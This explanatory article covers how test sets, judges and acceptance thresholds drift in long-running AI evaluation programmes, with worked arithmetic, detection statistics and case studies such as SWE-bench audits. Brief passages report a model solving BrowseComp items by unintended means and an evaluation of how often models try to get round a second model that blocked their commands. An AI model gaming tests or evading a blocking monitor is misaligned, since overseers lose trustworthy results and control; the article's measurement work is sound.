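# Dataset, threshold and judge drift in long-lived AI evaluation programmes

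## What is a long-lived evaluation programme, and which of its parts can move?

An AI evaluation programme is a set of tests, scoring methods and decision rules that an organisation applies to successive releases of AI systems over months or years. A software company might use one to decide whether to ship the next version of its chatbot. Developers of large AI models use them to report how a new model compares with the last, and to decide when a model has become capable enough to need extra safeguards. All these uses depend on comparing a current score with an earlier score or limit, which is sound only if the tests, scoring methods and decision rules have stayed the same. They often change, as people add test questions, vendors update the models that do the scoring, and managers rewrite the conditions for approval.

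*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a small programme used to decide on releases of an internal assistant for marketing analytics. Each time a developer merges new code, a script runs a bank of questions (initially 59) on the resulting build and computes five figures: task success, context kept across long research conversations, response time, safety tests passed, and "evidence coverage", the share of answers needing outside evidence that cite a source. Each figure has a written limit, which is 80% for task success and for evidence coverage. A build that meets every limit goes forward. One that misses narrowly waits for an engineer to review it, and one that falls below 70% of any target is rejected.

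The first build to go through this gate completed all 59 tasks without a fault but failed on evidence coverage. It cited a source in only half of the answers that needed one, below the 56% threshold for outright rejection. Two runs later, evidence coverage was 100% and the release passed.

Maiorano's question bank is the programme's *test set*, the inputs it uses to evaluate systems, along with any reference answers. The *input distribution* is how often each kind of input occurs, in the test set or in real use. Maiorano's bank mixes ordinary product questions, long multi-step requests, questions about features that do not exist, and attacks. The *judge* is whatever turns an answer into a score. Here it is a program that checks each answer and how the assistant reached it. Elsewhere it may be a human grader, a classifier (a model trained to sort texts into categories) or a language model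 with a scoring prompt. The *acceptance threshold* is the score or condition that a release must meet for approval, or that triggers extra safeguards.

The remaining part is the *harness*, the software that presents tasks to a system, gives it tools and collects its answers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes the evaluation harness, which runs the tests and records the results, from the agent harness, which lets a model use tools and act over many steps. The guide points out that testing an agent means testing the model and its agent harness together. A score can therefore change because someone rewrote the harness, even if the model stayed the same.

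### The decision rule

The simplest decision rule has one measure. The judge gives each of the N answers a score between 0 and 1, and the programme takes the mean:

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

The release passes if S is at least T, the acceptance threshold. The system under test contributes only its answers to this rule, and everything else in the rule is part of the programme.

A hypothetical system gets 95% of easy items right and 70% of hard ones. The test set is 60% easy and 40% hard, and the pass threshold T is 0.88. The system scores 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.85, so it fails. We can now keep the system fixed and change one part of the programme at a time.

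| What changes | Easy/hard mix | Judge | Score | T | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60/40 | as before | 0.85 | 0.88 | fails |
| Test set | 80/20 | as before | 0.90 | 0.88 | passes |
| Judge | 60/40 | more lenient by 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.88 | passes |
| Threshold | 60/40 | as before | 0.85 | 0.84 | passes |

Smaller changes than these would also let the system pass. If p is the share of easy items, the score is 0.70 + 0.25p, which reaches 0.88 when 72% of the items are easy. Even smaller changes are enough in combination. With 64% easy items, a judge more lenient by 0.01 and a threshold of 0.87, the system scores 0.87 and just passes, although nobody looking at any one of these adjustments would think the standard had changed.

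The same arithmetic can hide a decline. If the system falls to 93% on easy items and 65% on hard ones while the mix moves to 80/20, its score still rises from 0.85 to about 0.87.

Some programmes require more than a minimum mean score. *MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) proposes a rule for high-stakes uses in which the average judge score and the average human score must each reach a threshold, and every separately scored dimension of quality must also meet a minimum. Komarla and Szymanski tried their framework on a system that drafts statistical evidence for lawyers bringing claims under California's Racial Justice Act. The judge's average score was 0.92, but the system scored 0.74 on comparing statistical methods and 0.75 on stating the limits of the data, so it would have failed a uniform minimum of 0.80.

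A minimum score on hard items helps against only one of the three changes in the table, the change in item mix. If the programme also required 0.75 on hard items, the system would fail at any mix, because its hard-item score stays at 0.70 however few hard items there are. The minimum protects much less against a more lenient judge, since an extra 0.05 of leniency would also raise the hard-item score to 0.75, which is enough to pass.

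### Noise

A release can also pass by luck. An agent may complete a task on one run and fail it on the next, which is why Anthropic recommends several trials per task. Luck also matters more on smaller test sets. If each item is an independent draw with the odds above, the system whose expected score is 0.85 will score 0.88 or higher in nearly one run out of four on a 100-item test, but in fewer than one run out of 300 on a 1,000-item test with the same mix.

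Adding items and repeats reduces noise, which has no lasting direction, but it does not reduce drift. If a judge has become more lenient by 0.04, the score would still be 0.89 with a million items.

Telling the two apart requires knowing how much a part of the programme varies when nothing has happened to it. Zhang and Yang (2026) measured this for judges in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. They had adjacent versions of the same language models score a frozen collection of machine-learning research proposals with the same prompt, and ran each version twice to see how much its scores varied between runs. In one pair, the newer version of the open-weight model Qwen was more lenient than the older by about 0.3 standard deviations, and the confidence interval excluded zero. A team that replaced the older version with the newer one and kept its old threshold would have lowered its standard.

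Noise can also look like drift. A common way to monitor a judge is to compare its scores with human scores over a rolling window, using a z-test (a standard check on whether an average has moved) at the 5% level, and to repeat the test whenever a new score arrives. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran this procedure on streams of scores in which nothing changed, and it raised an alarm on 75% of them. The 5% error rate applies to a single test, and each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. Li's alternative is a test whose error guarantee holds under continuous checking.

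### Revision

A revision is a change that the programme's owners make on purpose and write down. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Sonnet 4.6 contains an example. (A system card is the document in which a developer sets out a model's tests and risks.) BrowseComp tests a model's ability to find obscure facts on the web. After launch, Anthropic improved the software that detects cheating on the test and found nine more solutions that the model had reached by unintended means. Anthropic marked them as incorrect without rerunning the test, which lowered the best single-agent score from 74.72% to 74.01%. Because the model and its answers were unchanged, readers can attribute the whole drop to the change in judging.

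*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had changed several benchmark figures in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra after first publishing it. Some of the new figures were better for Astra, and some were worse for Anthropic's models. All of the changes may have been proper corrections, but a reader who saw only one version of the page could not have known that the figures differed between versions. OpenAI did keep a change log in the model's formal system card, which notes, for example, that it revised some health scores because of a misconfigured test.

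Documenting a change does not make the old and new scores comparable, however, even when the change is clearly right. Suppose that 3% of the reference answers in a test set are wrong, and that last year's system answered all of those items correctly but was marked wrong. It scored 0.85, but would have scored 0.88 with a correct answer key. The team then fixes the key, and the next release scores 0.89. The recorded scores show a gain of 0.04, but 0.03 of that comes from the corrected key and only 0.01 from a better system.

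OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) advises against comparing its scores directly with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change over time. One of its main safety test sets exists because recent models had scored close to the maximum on the older one. Keeping only the old set would have preserved the comparison but left little room to measure improvement. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 similarly reports updating a suite of tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with new threats.

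Where practical, evaluators can correct for a change in a test by running an old system again on the new version. One evaluation in the Astra card measures how often a model tries to get round a second model that has blocked one of its commands. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs on the original test. OpenAI later updated the test slightly and reported 7.3% for the same model. If a new release scored 6% on the updated test, it would look worse than Sol when compared with the original 5%, even though it did better than Sol on the same test.

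GPT-5.6 Sol serves here as a *reference release*, an old system (or its stored outputs) kept unchanged so that later tests can be checked against it. It may not have stayed unchanged, since OpenAI notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions of them. The 2.3 points could also include some noise. *Linking* means placing scores from two versions of a test on one scale, using items or systems common to both. Komarla and Szymanski apply a strict form of this idea to rubrics, the written criteria by which a judge scores. After a team revises its rubric, they allow comparison only on the dimensions that did not change.

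Maiorano's programme shows the problem with having no link. The question bank grew from 59 questions to 133 in four weeks. Task success showed a statistically significant decline over the same period, though it never fell below 91.5%. Maiorano attributes the decline to harder questions, which is plausible because the additions included traps and attacks. But the overall success rate could also have fallen because the assistant was slowly getting worse at the original 59 questions. Separate results for those 59 at each release would show whether that happened.

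Komarla and Szymanski ask teams to close each round of testing with a dated, versioned card that records the rubric, the judge, the thresholds and the reasons for each choice. They also ask teams to set the thresholds before seeing the scores, so that nobody can pick one to suit a result. They acknowledge on their own card that they did not do this in their trial.

### Drift, and the words for it

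Drift is a lasting change in some part of the programme that the people comparing the scores have not allowed for. The change can be deliberate. For example, when a vendor updates a model but keeps its name, the judge has drifted for any customer who uses that model as a judge and doesn't know about the update.

*Dataset drift* is a change over time in the test set's input distribution, or in how well the set matches real use or current facts. *Threshold drift* is a change over time in what a release must show to pass, whether or not the written threshold changes. A team that keeps T at 0.88 but starts passing releases on the best of three runs has moved its threshold. *Judge drift* is a change over time in how a judge scores, measured against a fixed standard. Working out which of these caused a given result is a separate problem. A *revalidation* is a planned check that a test set, judge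 or threshold still does what the programme adopted it to do.

Machine learning has older terms for two kinds of dataset drift. Covariate shift is a change in how often different inputs occur while the right answer to each stays the same, as when the mix in the example went from 60/40 to 80/20. Concept drift, as *A Scalable Approach to Covariate and Concept Drift Management* (2024) defines it, is a change in the relation between inputs and right answers, as when an election makes a reference answer about who holds an office out of date. Usage varies, and *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a survey of the field, uses "concept drift" for both kinds of change.

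The term "judge drift" is used even more loosely. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use it for a fixed judge that loses agreement with human graders because the cases have changed. For example, a judge developed using polite complaints to an online shop may stop matching human graders' scores when customers become sarcastic, even though nobody has changed the model or its prompt. Li uses the term only for a judge that has itself changed, through an unannounced version update or an edited prompt.

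The disagreement matters in practice because the usual tool for catching judge drift, the *anchor set*, detects only the second kind. An anchor set is a fixed set of answers with frozen human scores, which the current judge re-scores at regular intervals. A change in the judge can move the gap between its scores and the human ones. If only the customers have changed, the anchors are still the same, so the judge will score them as before, apart from noise.

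## How does the mix of test inputs shift, and how is the shift measured?

The mix of inputs can drift in two ways. If a programme freezes its test set, people may start using the system differently, until the set no longer resembles real use. Scores stay comparable between releases but become less informative about what users will experience. If the programme keeps adding fresh material, the set can stay close to current use, but each refresh may change the mix, and that alone may change the score.

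### How real use moves away from a frozen test set

The largest public studies of how people use AI assistants come from the companies that run them. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, had a language model sort about 1.1 million conversations with OpenAI's chatbot by topic. The shares changed a great deal in a year:

| Topic | July 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
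| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Practical guidance | about 29% | about 29% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | about 5% |
| Multimedia | 2% | just over 7% |
| All other topics (the remainder) | about 7% | about 11% |

If a team had built a test set in July 2024 to match these shares, more than a third of its items would still test writing a year later, when writing made up less than a quarter of use. Only one item in 50 would involve images or other media, compared with about one in 14 messages in actual use.

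The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to existing users who began using ChatGPT for other things, rather than to new users. A team therefore can't avoid this shift by testing only on what its established customers do. The fall in technical help may have a different cause, since many programmers had moved to dedicated coding tools. Their requests would then be missing from ChatGPT's logs but common in another product's.

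New features also change what people ask for. Multimedia requests jumped in April 2025, when ChatGPT gained better image generation, and stayed well above their earlier level. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that they made up 7.8% of messages after another image release in April 2026. It also reported that users over 35 were sending a growing share of messages in almost every country, and that their share rose by more than ten percentage points within a year in France and Czechia.

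The mix of uses can shift noticeably within a few months. In its March report on Claude use, Anthropic (2026) compared November 2025 with February 2026. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations in the Claude app, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of conversations, after rising slightly from 23% to 24% over the previous three months.

Some of this was seasonal. Students in several countries were on winter break during the February sample, so some of the coursework will have returned after the break. Anthropic (2026) found even larger swings in its June report, which used daily data. Personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A team that drew one sample on a Wednesday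 and the next on a Saturday would see personal use rise by twice as much as it did between November and February. Comparing whole weeks is safer than comparing single days, and comparing the same season in different years is safer still.

Teams with little usage data of their own can consult OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers July 2024 to September 2026. It excludes business accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, so a company that sells software to accountants would learn more from a few thousand of its own logs.

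### How a refreshed test set changes its own mix

Chatbot Arena, a public website run by the company LMArena, has no fixed test set. Visitors type a prompt, compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and LMArena turns the votes into a leaderboard. The mix of prompts therefore depends on who visits and what they ask. LMArena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* found that roughly 75% of each day's prompts had no close match from an earlier day. That makes it hard for a developer to train a model on the exact questions in advance, although *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) suggests that developers with more models and comparisons on the site may be able to adapt to its typical mix of prompts.

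The website's design may also affect the mix of prompts. When LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations and analysed its data from April to July 2025, it compared the categories, languages and topics of prompts before and after the launch of a new interface. The voters can also change, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* even after controlling for the prompts.

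*A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes how LMArena fixes the score of an old open-weight model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 each time it recalculates the ratings. This stops the whole scale from drifting up or down, but it does not correct for a change in the mix of prompts. For example, a newer model might beat Mixtral in 60% of general conversations and 80% of coding ones. If coding makes up 20% of prompts, the newer model wins 64% of the time, which is a lead of about 100 points on the Elo scale (the rating system from chess). If coding grows to 50% of prompts, it wins 70% of the time and leads by about 147 points, so its rating rises from 1214 to 1261 even though neither model has changed.

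Separate leaderboards by category help more, because a change in the share of coding prompts does not affect a coding leaderboard. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records the launch of eight occupational leaderboards in November 2025, along with one for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total. Prompts within a category can still get harder or easier.

### How much the shift affects results

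Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured how quickly old test results lose their value. They used three large collections of web text that developers use to train language models, the longest covering 2013 to 2025. A model converted each document into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The average embedding for each year moved steadily away from the 2013 average. Within a single collection, the shift grew roughly as large as the 2013 gap between two of the collections.

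Some of that shift came from how the pages were collected rather than from changes in the web itself. The topics shifted most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections, widened the range of sites it visited. In an evaluation programme, a new logging rule or sampling script can similarly look like a change in what users want.

For the main experiment, Thomas and colleagues assembled 12 datasets of dated items. The tasks included answering questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020, classifying US patents granted from 2006 to 2024, and identifying the causes of software vulnerabilities. They ran 19 open-weight systems and scored each one separately on each year's items. The systems and scoring rules stayed the same, so any yearly change in a system's score came from the items, apart from noise.

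They then tried to predict each year's score using only the scores on earlier items. The usual practice is to pool everything into one average. The alternatives were to use the latest period alone, or to feed the whole series to Chronos-2, a model built for forecasting. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

| Prediction from | Next year | Next month |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier periods | 3.1 | 2.2 |
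| Latest period only | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Using only the latest year takes almost no effort and removes about a third of the error. That is about one percentage point, which matters for few releases other than those close to their acceptance threshold. The advantage was much larger on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new programming problems, where the pooled average was off by 15.5 points in predicting the next month's score and the latest month's score was off by 8.5.

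Memorised problems can't account for most of the latest month's advantage on LiveCodeBench. Models may have seen the older problems during training, which would inflate their scores, so Thomas and colleagues used only problems published after each model's training data ended. The latest month still reduced the error by 39%, compared with 45% in the full data.

Newer items can be harder or easier than old ones, depending on the task. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did worse on recent items than on old ones when matching citations to scientific papers, but better when answering questions about the news. A team therefore has to measure the effect for each task rather than apply a standard yearly correction to its scores.

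Pooling can also lead a team to choose the wrong system. In one dataset, where the task was to assign scientific papers to subject categories from their titles, the pooled average favoured Llama 3.1 70B in all 11 years that Thomas and colleagues tested, although a Qwen3 model with reasoning switched on was the best of the 19 systems in ten of them. Llama had done better in the older years, which kept outweighing the recent ones in the average.

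Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026), in *Still Fresh?*, found much more stable rankings in a test of document search. They used 203 questions that programmers had asked about LangChain, a toolkit for building software on language models. The questions stayed the same, but the documents came from snapshots of ten code repositories in October 2024 and October 2025. Over that year, LangChain's own repository lost two thirds of its documents, and its share of the relevant documents fell from 51% to 25%. Most of the information survived elsewhere, and the newer collection supported all but one of the 640 key facts needed to answer the questions.

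Kuissi and colleagues ran 14 search systems on both collections, after a language model had re-judged which documents were relevant. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of systems ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in reversed order, divided by the total number of pairs. For recall (the share of all relevant documents that appear in the first 50 results), tau was 0.978. Fourteen systems make 91 pairs, so this means one pair swapped places.

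The ranking was less steady on other measures. Tau was 0.846 (seven reversed pairs) on a measure that rewards relevant and varied documents near the top of the list, and 0.692 (14 reversed pairs) on coverage, the share of key facts that the first 20 results support. One small Qwen3 model dropped from fifth place to ninth. A team that needed complete answers should therefore have run the test again, although the old ranking was still reliable enough for choosing a search system by recall.

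### Why a ranking can survive when the scores do not

In a hypothetical example, a support assistant, system A, passes 90% of simple questions, 80% of how-to questions and 60% of troubleshooting questions. Over time, simple questions fall from 50% to 35% of the test inputs, how-to questions stay at 30%, and troubleshooting questions rise from 20% to 35%. System B is slightly worse than system A on simple questions and better on troubleshooting questions.

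| System | Simple | How-to | Troubleshooting | Mean at 50/30/20 | Mean at 35/30/35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 60% | 81.0% | 76.5% |
| B | 85% | 80% | 70% | 80.5% | 78.3% |

System A falls from 0.81 to 0.765 without any change to the system itself. It also loses its lead. If pₖ is the share of inputs in category k, and aₖ and bₖ are the two systems' pass rates there, then

A's lead = Σ pₖ (aₖ − bₖ)

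A leads B by 5 points on simple questions and trails by 10 on troubleshooting, so the overall ranking depends on the mix. If A were at least as good as B in every category, every term in the sum would be zero or positive, and no change in the mix could put B ahead. Shifts in the mix are therefore more likely to change rankings when systems have different strengths.

Thomas and colleagues split each prediction error into a part common to all 19 systems and a part specific to one, since only the specific part can affect a ranking. For monthly predictions, using the latest month instead of the pooled average cut the total error by 19.8% but the specific part by only 3.3%. Most of the change the latest month captured was items getting harder or easier for all systems, and it was slightly worse than the pooled average for picking the best one. For yearly predictions, using the latest year cut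 the specific part by 25.5% and helped to pick the best system.

A stable ranking is little help to a programme with a fixed acceptance threshold, because a shift in inputs can still turn a pass into a failure. One of the 14 systems in the search experiment was BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the question and has no model to update. It came last on coverage in both years, but its score fell from 0.576 to 0.489. A programme with a threshold of 0.55 would have accepted it in 2024 and rejected it in 2025.

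### Four ways to detect a shift

The simplest detectors compare category shares. The *population stability index*, which comes from credit scoring, takes the old share pₖ and the new share qₖ of each category and computes

PSI = Σ (qₖ − pₖ) × ln(qₖ / pₖ)

For the support assistant, simple questions contribute (0.35 − 0.50) × ln(0.35/0.50) = 0.053. How-to questions contribute nothing because their share is unchanged, and troubleshooting contributes (0.35 − 0.20) × ln(0.35/0.20) = 0.084. The total is about 0.14. A common rule of thumb treats a value below 0.1 as little change and one above 0.25 as a major shift, so this shift is moderate. The same formula gives roughly 0.24 for the year's change in ChatGPT topics.

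The index fails when a category is empty in one of the samples, because the logarithm becomes infinite. To avoid this, analysts usually merge small categories or add a small amount to each count, and the result can depend heavily on which they choose.

*Jensen-Shannon divergence* avoids the problem by comparing each mix with the average of the two, which here is 42.5%, 30% and 27.5%. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from that average is Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/mₖ), where pₖ is a category's share in the mix and mₖ is its average share. It is 0.0176 for the old mix and 0.0165 for the new one, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is their mean, 0.017. The measure is zero for identical mixes and reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, when the two samples have no category in common.

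The result depends on the software. Some programs use logarithms to base 2, which turns the same 0.017 into 0.025. Others return the square root, 0.13. A team that changes its statistics library but keeps its old alarm level could mistake the new formula for a shift in its users.

Neither measure can detect a change inside a category. If troubleshooting questions keep their share but become longer and more technical, both will be zero. *Maximum mean discrepancy* compares the inputs themselves, and works as follows:

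1. Convert every old and new input into an embedding, using the same embedding model for both.
2. Choose a similarity function that is close to 1 for neighbouring embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones.
3. Compute the average similarity between pairs of old inputs, between pairs of new inputs, and between old and new inputs.
4. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third. The result is the squared discrepancy.

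If the average similarity is 0.62 among old inputs, 0.60 among new inputs, and 0.58 between old and new inputs, the result is 0.62 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.06. If both samples came from the same source, all three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero. Thomas and colleagues used a simple version of this measure, the distance between yearly average embeddings. It detects a shift in the average but would miss inputs becoming more varied around the same average. They checked the spread separately and found it had barely changed.

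The fourth method is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new. The team labels each input by its period, trains the classifier on part of the data and tests it on the rest. With equal numbers of inputs from both periods, an accuracy near 50% means the classifier found no usable difference. On 1,000 held-out inputs, random guessing would score above 53% only about 3% of the time.

This method has the advantage that someone can read the inputs that the classifier most confidently labels as new and see what has changed. The change is sometimes trivial. If a new version of the app adds "Sent from mobile" to every message, the classifier may reach 99% accuracy even though people are asking the same questions. The accuracy measures how easily the classifier can recognise the change, which may have nothing to do with how much the change affects the score.

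### The noise floor, and checks by category

Two samples from an unchanged source will still differ a little. To find out how much, a team can split one set at random into two halves, compute the drift measure between them, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The value that only 5% of the splits exceed is a reasonable noise floor. The halves should be about as large as the samples the team will later compare, because smaller samples differ more.

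With three categories like those of the support assistant and 200 inputs in each half, the floor for the population stability index is about 0.06, so the shift of 0.14 is real. With 50 inputs in each half, the floor rises to about 0.24, and 0.14 could easily be chance. More categories also raise the floor. With 20 categories and 200 inputs in each half, the index averages about 0.2 when nothing has changed, so a team using the usual 0.1 limit would falsely detect drift almost every time.

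Comparing random halves of the data does not capture ordinary variation from week to week, because each half contains the same mix of weekdays, weekends and holidays. For a programme that samples its logs weekly, comparing several uneventful weeks with one another gives a higher and more realistic noise floor.

Checks on the whole set can also miss changes in small categories. Suppose that questions about self-harm fall from 2% of a test set to 1%. The change adds only 0.007 to the index, but the programme now has half as many items for judging one of its most serious risks. It makes sense to track the count in each important category and to run the embedding or classifier test within each one. Testing categories separately produces more false alarms, about one for every 20 unchanged categories tested at the 5% level. Dividing the 5% by the number of categories controls the overall false-alarm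 rate but means that the tests miss some smaller shifts.

### Reweighting to a common mix

If only the category shares have changed, a team can undo the effect on the score. It gives every item in category k the weight pₖ/qₖ, the old share divided by the new one. For the support assistant, each simple question counts 0.50/0.35 = 1.43 times, each how-to question once, and each troubleshooting question 0.20/0.35 = 0.57 times. The weighted mean for system A is then

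0.50 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.81

which is the original score. The apparent decline of 4.5 points has gone, as it should, because the system never changed.

The old mix is the right one for comparing a new release with an earlier one. The current mix is better for estimating what users will experience now, and a team can use recent logs to reweight a frozen test set towards it. System A's figures of 0.81 and 0.765 are both correct, for different purposes, and a programme can report both if it keeps the category and date of every item. Many benchmarks discard the dates when they pool their items, so Thomas and colleagues recommend preserving them.

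Reweighting fails if a category has disappeared from the new set, because there are no items left to weight. It also fails if the items within a category have changed. Suppose the new troubleshooting questions are harder and system A passes only 50% of them. The reweighted score falls two points to 0.79, but a worse system could produce the same drop, and reweighting can't distinguish the two causes. Finer categories help if they separate the harder questions from the easier ones. Outdated reference answers cause a similar problem because they also change the pass rate within a category.

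Large weights make the score less precise even when the method is valid. Suppose a category made up 20% of the old set but only ten of the 1,000 items in the new one. Each of those ten must count 20 times, so one lucky answer moves the score by two points. A standard formula for the effective number of items, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each item, gives about 215, so the score is roughly as precise as one from 215 equally weighted items. In the support assistant's case the loss is mild, with an effective number of about 886 out of 1,000.

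The classifier from the previous method can also supply weights without sorting inputs into categories. If it trained on equal numbers of old and new inputs and gives a new input a 75% probability of coming from the old set, that input gets a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3. This works only where the two sets overlap. If the classifier separates them almost perfectly, nearly every new input gets a weight close to zero, and the score depends on a few inputs.

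### Matching a refresh to the original set

A programme can avoid much of this by controlling the mix when it collects new items. In *MMBench-Live*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built an automated system to refresh MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. For each type of task, a model describes what a sample of the original items tend to have in common, such as image style or how often the images contain text. The system then searches for recent images, and another model checks the first ten results against that description. If fewer than seven fit, the system rewrites the search and tries again, with a limit of three rounds. It then filters the remaining images one by one, generates questions and checks the answers.

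A refresh produced 5,900 new items in one to two hours for about $30. To test whether the matching helped, Liu and colleagues also collected images without the description and the feedback. They compared both collections with the original using FID, a distance between two sets of image embeddings based on their averages and spread. The distance was 0.183 with matching and 0.204 without. That gap is many times larger than the variation between repeated samples, so matching helped, but it reduced the distance by only about a tenth.

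The refreshed set ranked models similarly overall, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two versions, though that figure is fragile because only six models were compared. When Liu and colleagues compared scores for each model on each task, the correlation fell to 0.43. The new version may be enough to show which model is best overall, but a team that relies on results for one task, such as reading text in images, would need to link the versions by running old systems on both.

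Matching also preserves whatever was unrepresentative about the original. MMBench's questions about spatial relations often involve maps, and the most common answers are compass directions such as north and east. The refreshed set has twice as many kinds of answer, but compass directions still dominate it. If users mostly ask where things are in a photograph of a room, successive refreshes can agree closely with the original and still not test the kind of question users ask.

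## What happens when a test set ages and has to be replaced?

The items in a test set can come to measure something else even if the programme never edits them and people keep using the system in the same way. Events make some reference answers wrong. Developers gather new training data, some of which contains the solutions. Once systems improve enough to pass nearly every item, many of their remaining failures are on faulty items. Eventually the team has to replace the set and needs a way to compare scores on the new set with scores on the old one.

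### Reference answers that go out of date

SelfAware, a 2023 question set, includes a question about the world's most populous country and lists China as the answer. India is now the correct answer, but a system that gives it is marked wrong. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined five widely used sets of factual questions to find out how common such outdated answers are.

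Jiang and colleagues first used a language model to pick out the time-sensitive questions, meaning those whose factual answers can change. In a check against human labels on 150 questions, the model caught every time-sensitive question and labelled 90% of the 150 correctly. On 18 and 19 July 2025, an automated system searched Wikipedia and the wider web for the current answers. The researchers counted a question as outdated if its current answer differed from the reference answer.

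| Question set | Year | Time-sensitive questions | Outdated, as a share of these | Outdated, as a share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2% | 37% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 14% | 64% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10% | 24% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 20% | 37% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11% | 28% | 3.2% |

Between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive questions in these sets were outdated. But outdated questions make up less than a tenth of each set, because most questions have answers that never change.

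The estimates are rough and probably too high. Human checkers reviewed 105 of the retrieved answers and found about 10% inaccurate. An inaccurate answer will usually differ from the reference, which makes a good item look outdated. The BoolQ figure is especially hard to believe because the questions have yes-or-no answers, so even random guesses would differ from the reference answers only about half the time.

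Outdated reference answers lower some systems' scores more than others. On TruthfulQA's time-sensitive questions, GPT-4o-mini gave a currently correct answer that was marked wrong 23% of the time, compared with 8% for the weaker Llama 3 8B. This lowers GPT-4o-mini's score on the whole set by about 4.5 points and Llama's by about 1.6, so a team comparing the two would underestimate GPT-4o-mini's lead.

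Correcting the reference answers is sometimes not enough. Each BoolQ question comes with a passage, which can also be out of date. When one Qwen2.5 model answered without the passages, its answers matched current facts slightly more often than they matched the reference answers, but with the passages they matched current facts 12 percentage points less often. Updating only the reference answers would penalise systems for reading an outdated passage correctly.

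When a question is still sound but its answer key is out of date, the problem is fairly easy to fix. A team that has stored the answers its old releases gave can correct the key and rescore them all without rerunning the old systems.

### Leaked solutions and the score ceiling

*Contamination* occurs when a system's training data includes test items or their solutions. The system may then recall an answer it could not have worked out, so its score overstates how well it would do on new problems of the same kind.

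Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish contamination from training on the test task, a legitimate practice that also distorts comparisons. Developers often know what kinds of task a popular test contains and train for them. For example, a developer who expects multiple-choice science questions might train a model on thousands of similar ones. Keeping the test items secret prevents leaks but not this practice.

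Rising scores also make mistakes in the test set matter more. Suppose 5% of items have a fault that makes every system fail them. When a system solves half of the sound items, the faulty ones cause about one in ten of its failures. When it solves 95% of the sound items, they cause just over half. The system then scores about 90%, and no later release can score above 95%. If scores level off there, a team may conclude that the systems have stopped improving, when in fact the test has no items left that could show an improvement.

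### Three versions of a coding test

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, has had both faulty items and leaks. Each task gives a system a code repository and the text of a real issue that programmers later resolved. The system writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. These tests are the task's judge, so a badly written test makes the item faulty.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the first repair. OpenAI had found tasks that were nearly impossible. In one, the issue was about a program ignoring one of its settings, but the hidden test required a warning message with exact wording that wasn't in the issue. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each. They dropped a task if any of its three reviewers saw a serious problem, which eliminated 68.3%, and chose 500 of the rest for SWE-bench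 Verified.

The same GPT-4o model's best score rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one. Part of the rise could have come from a larger share of easy tasks, so OpenAI compared scores within difficulty bands. Scores rose there too, as expected if the review had removed impossible tasks from every band. OpenAI also warned that models had probably seen some of the tasks in training, because the tasks came from public code.

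OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why models still failed some tasks, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, even though all 138 had passed the 2024 review. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the issue did not mention, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, they checked for extra features that the issue did not describe.

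Those percentages amount to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the set. If no system could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

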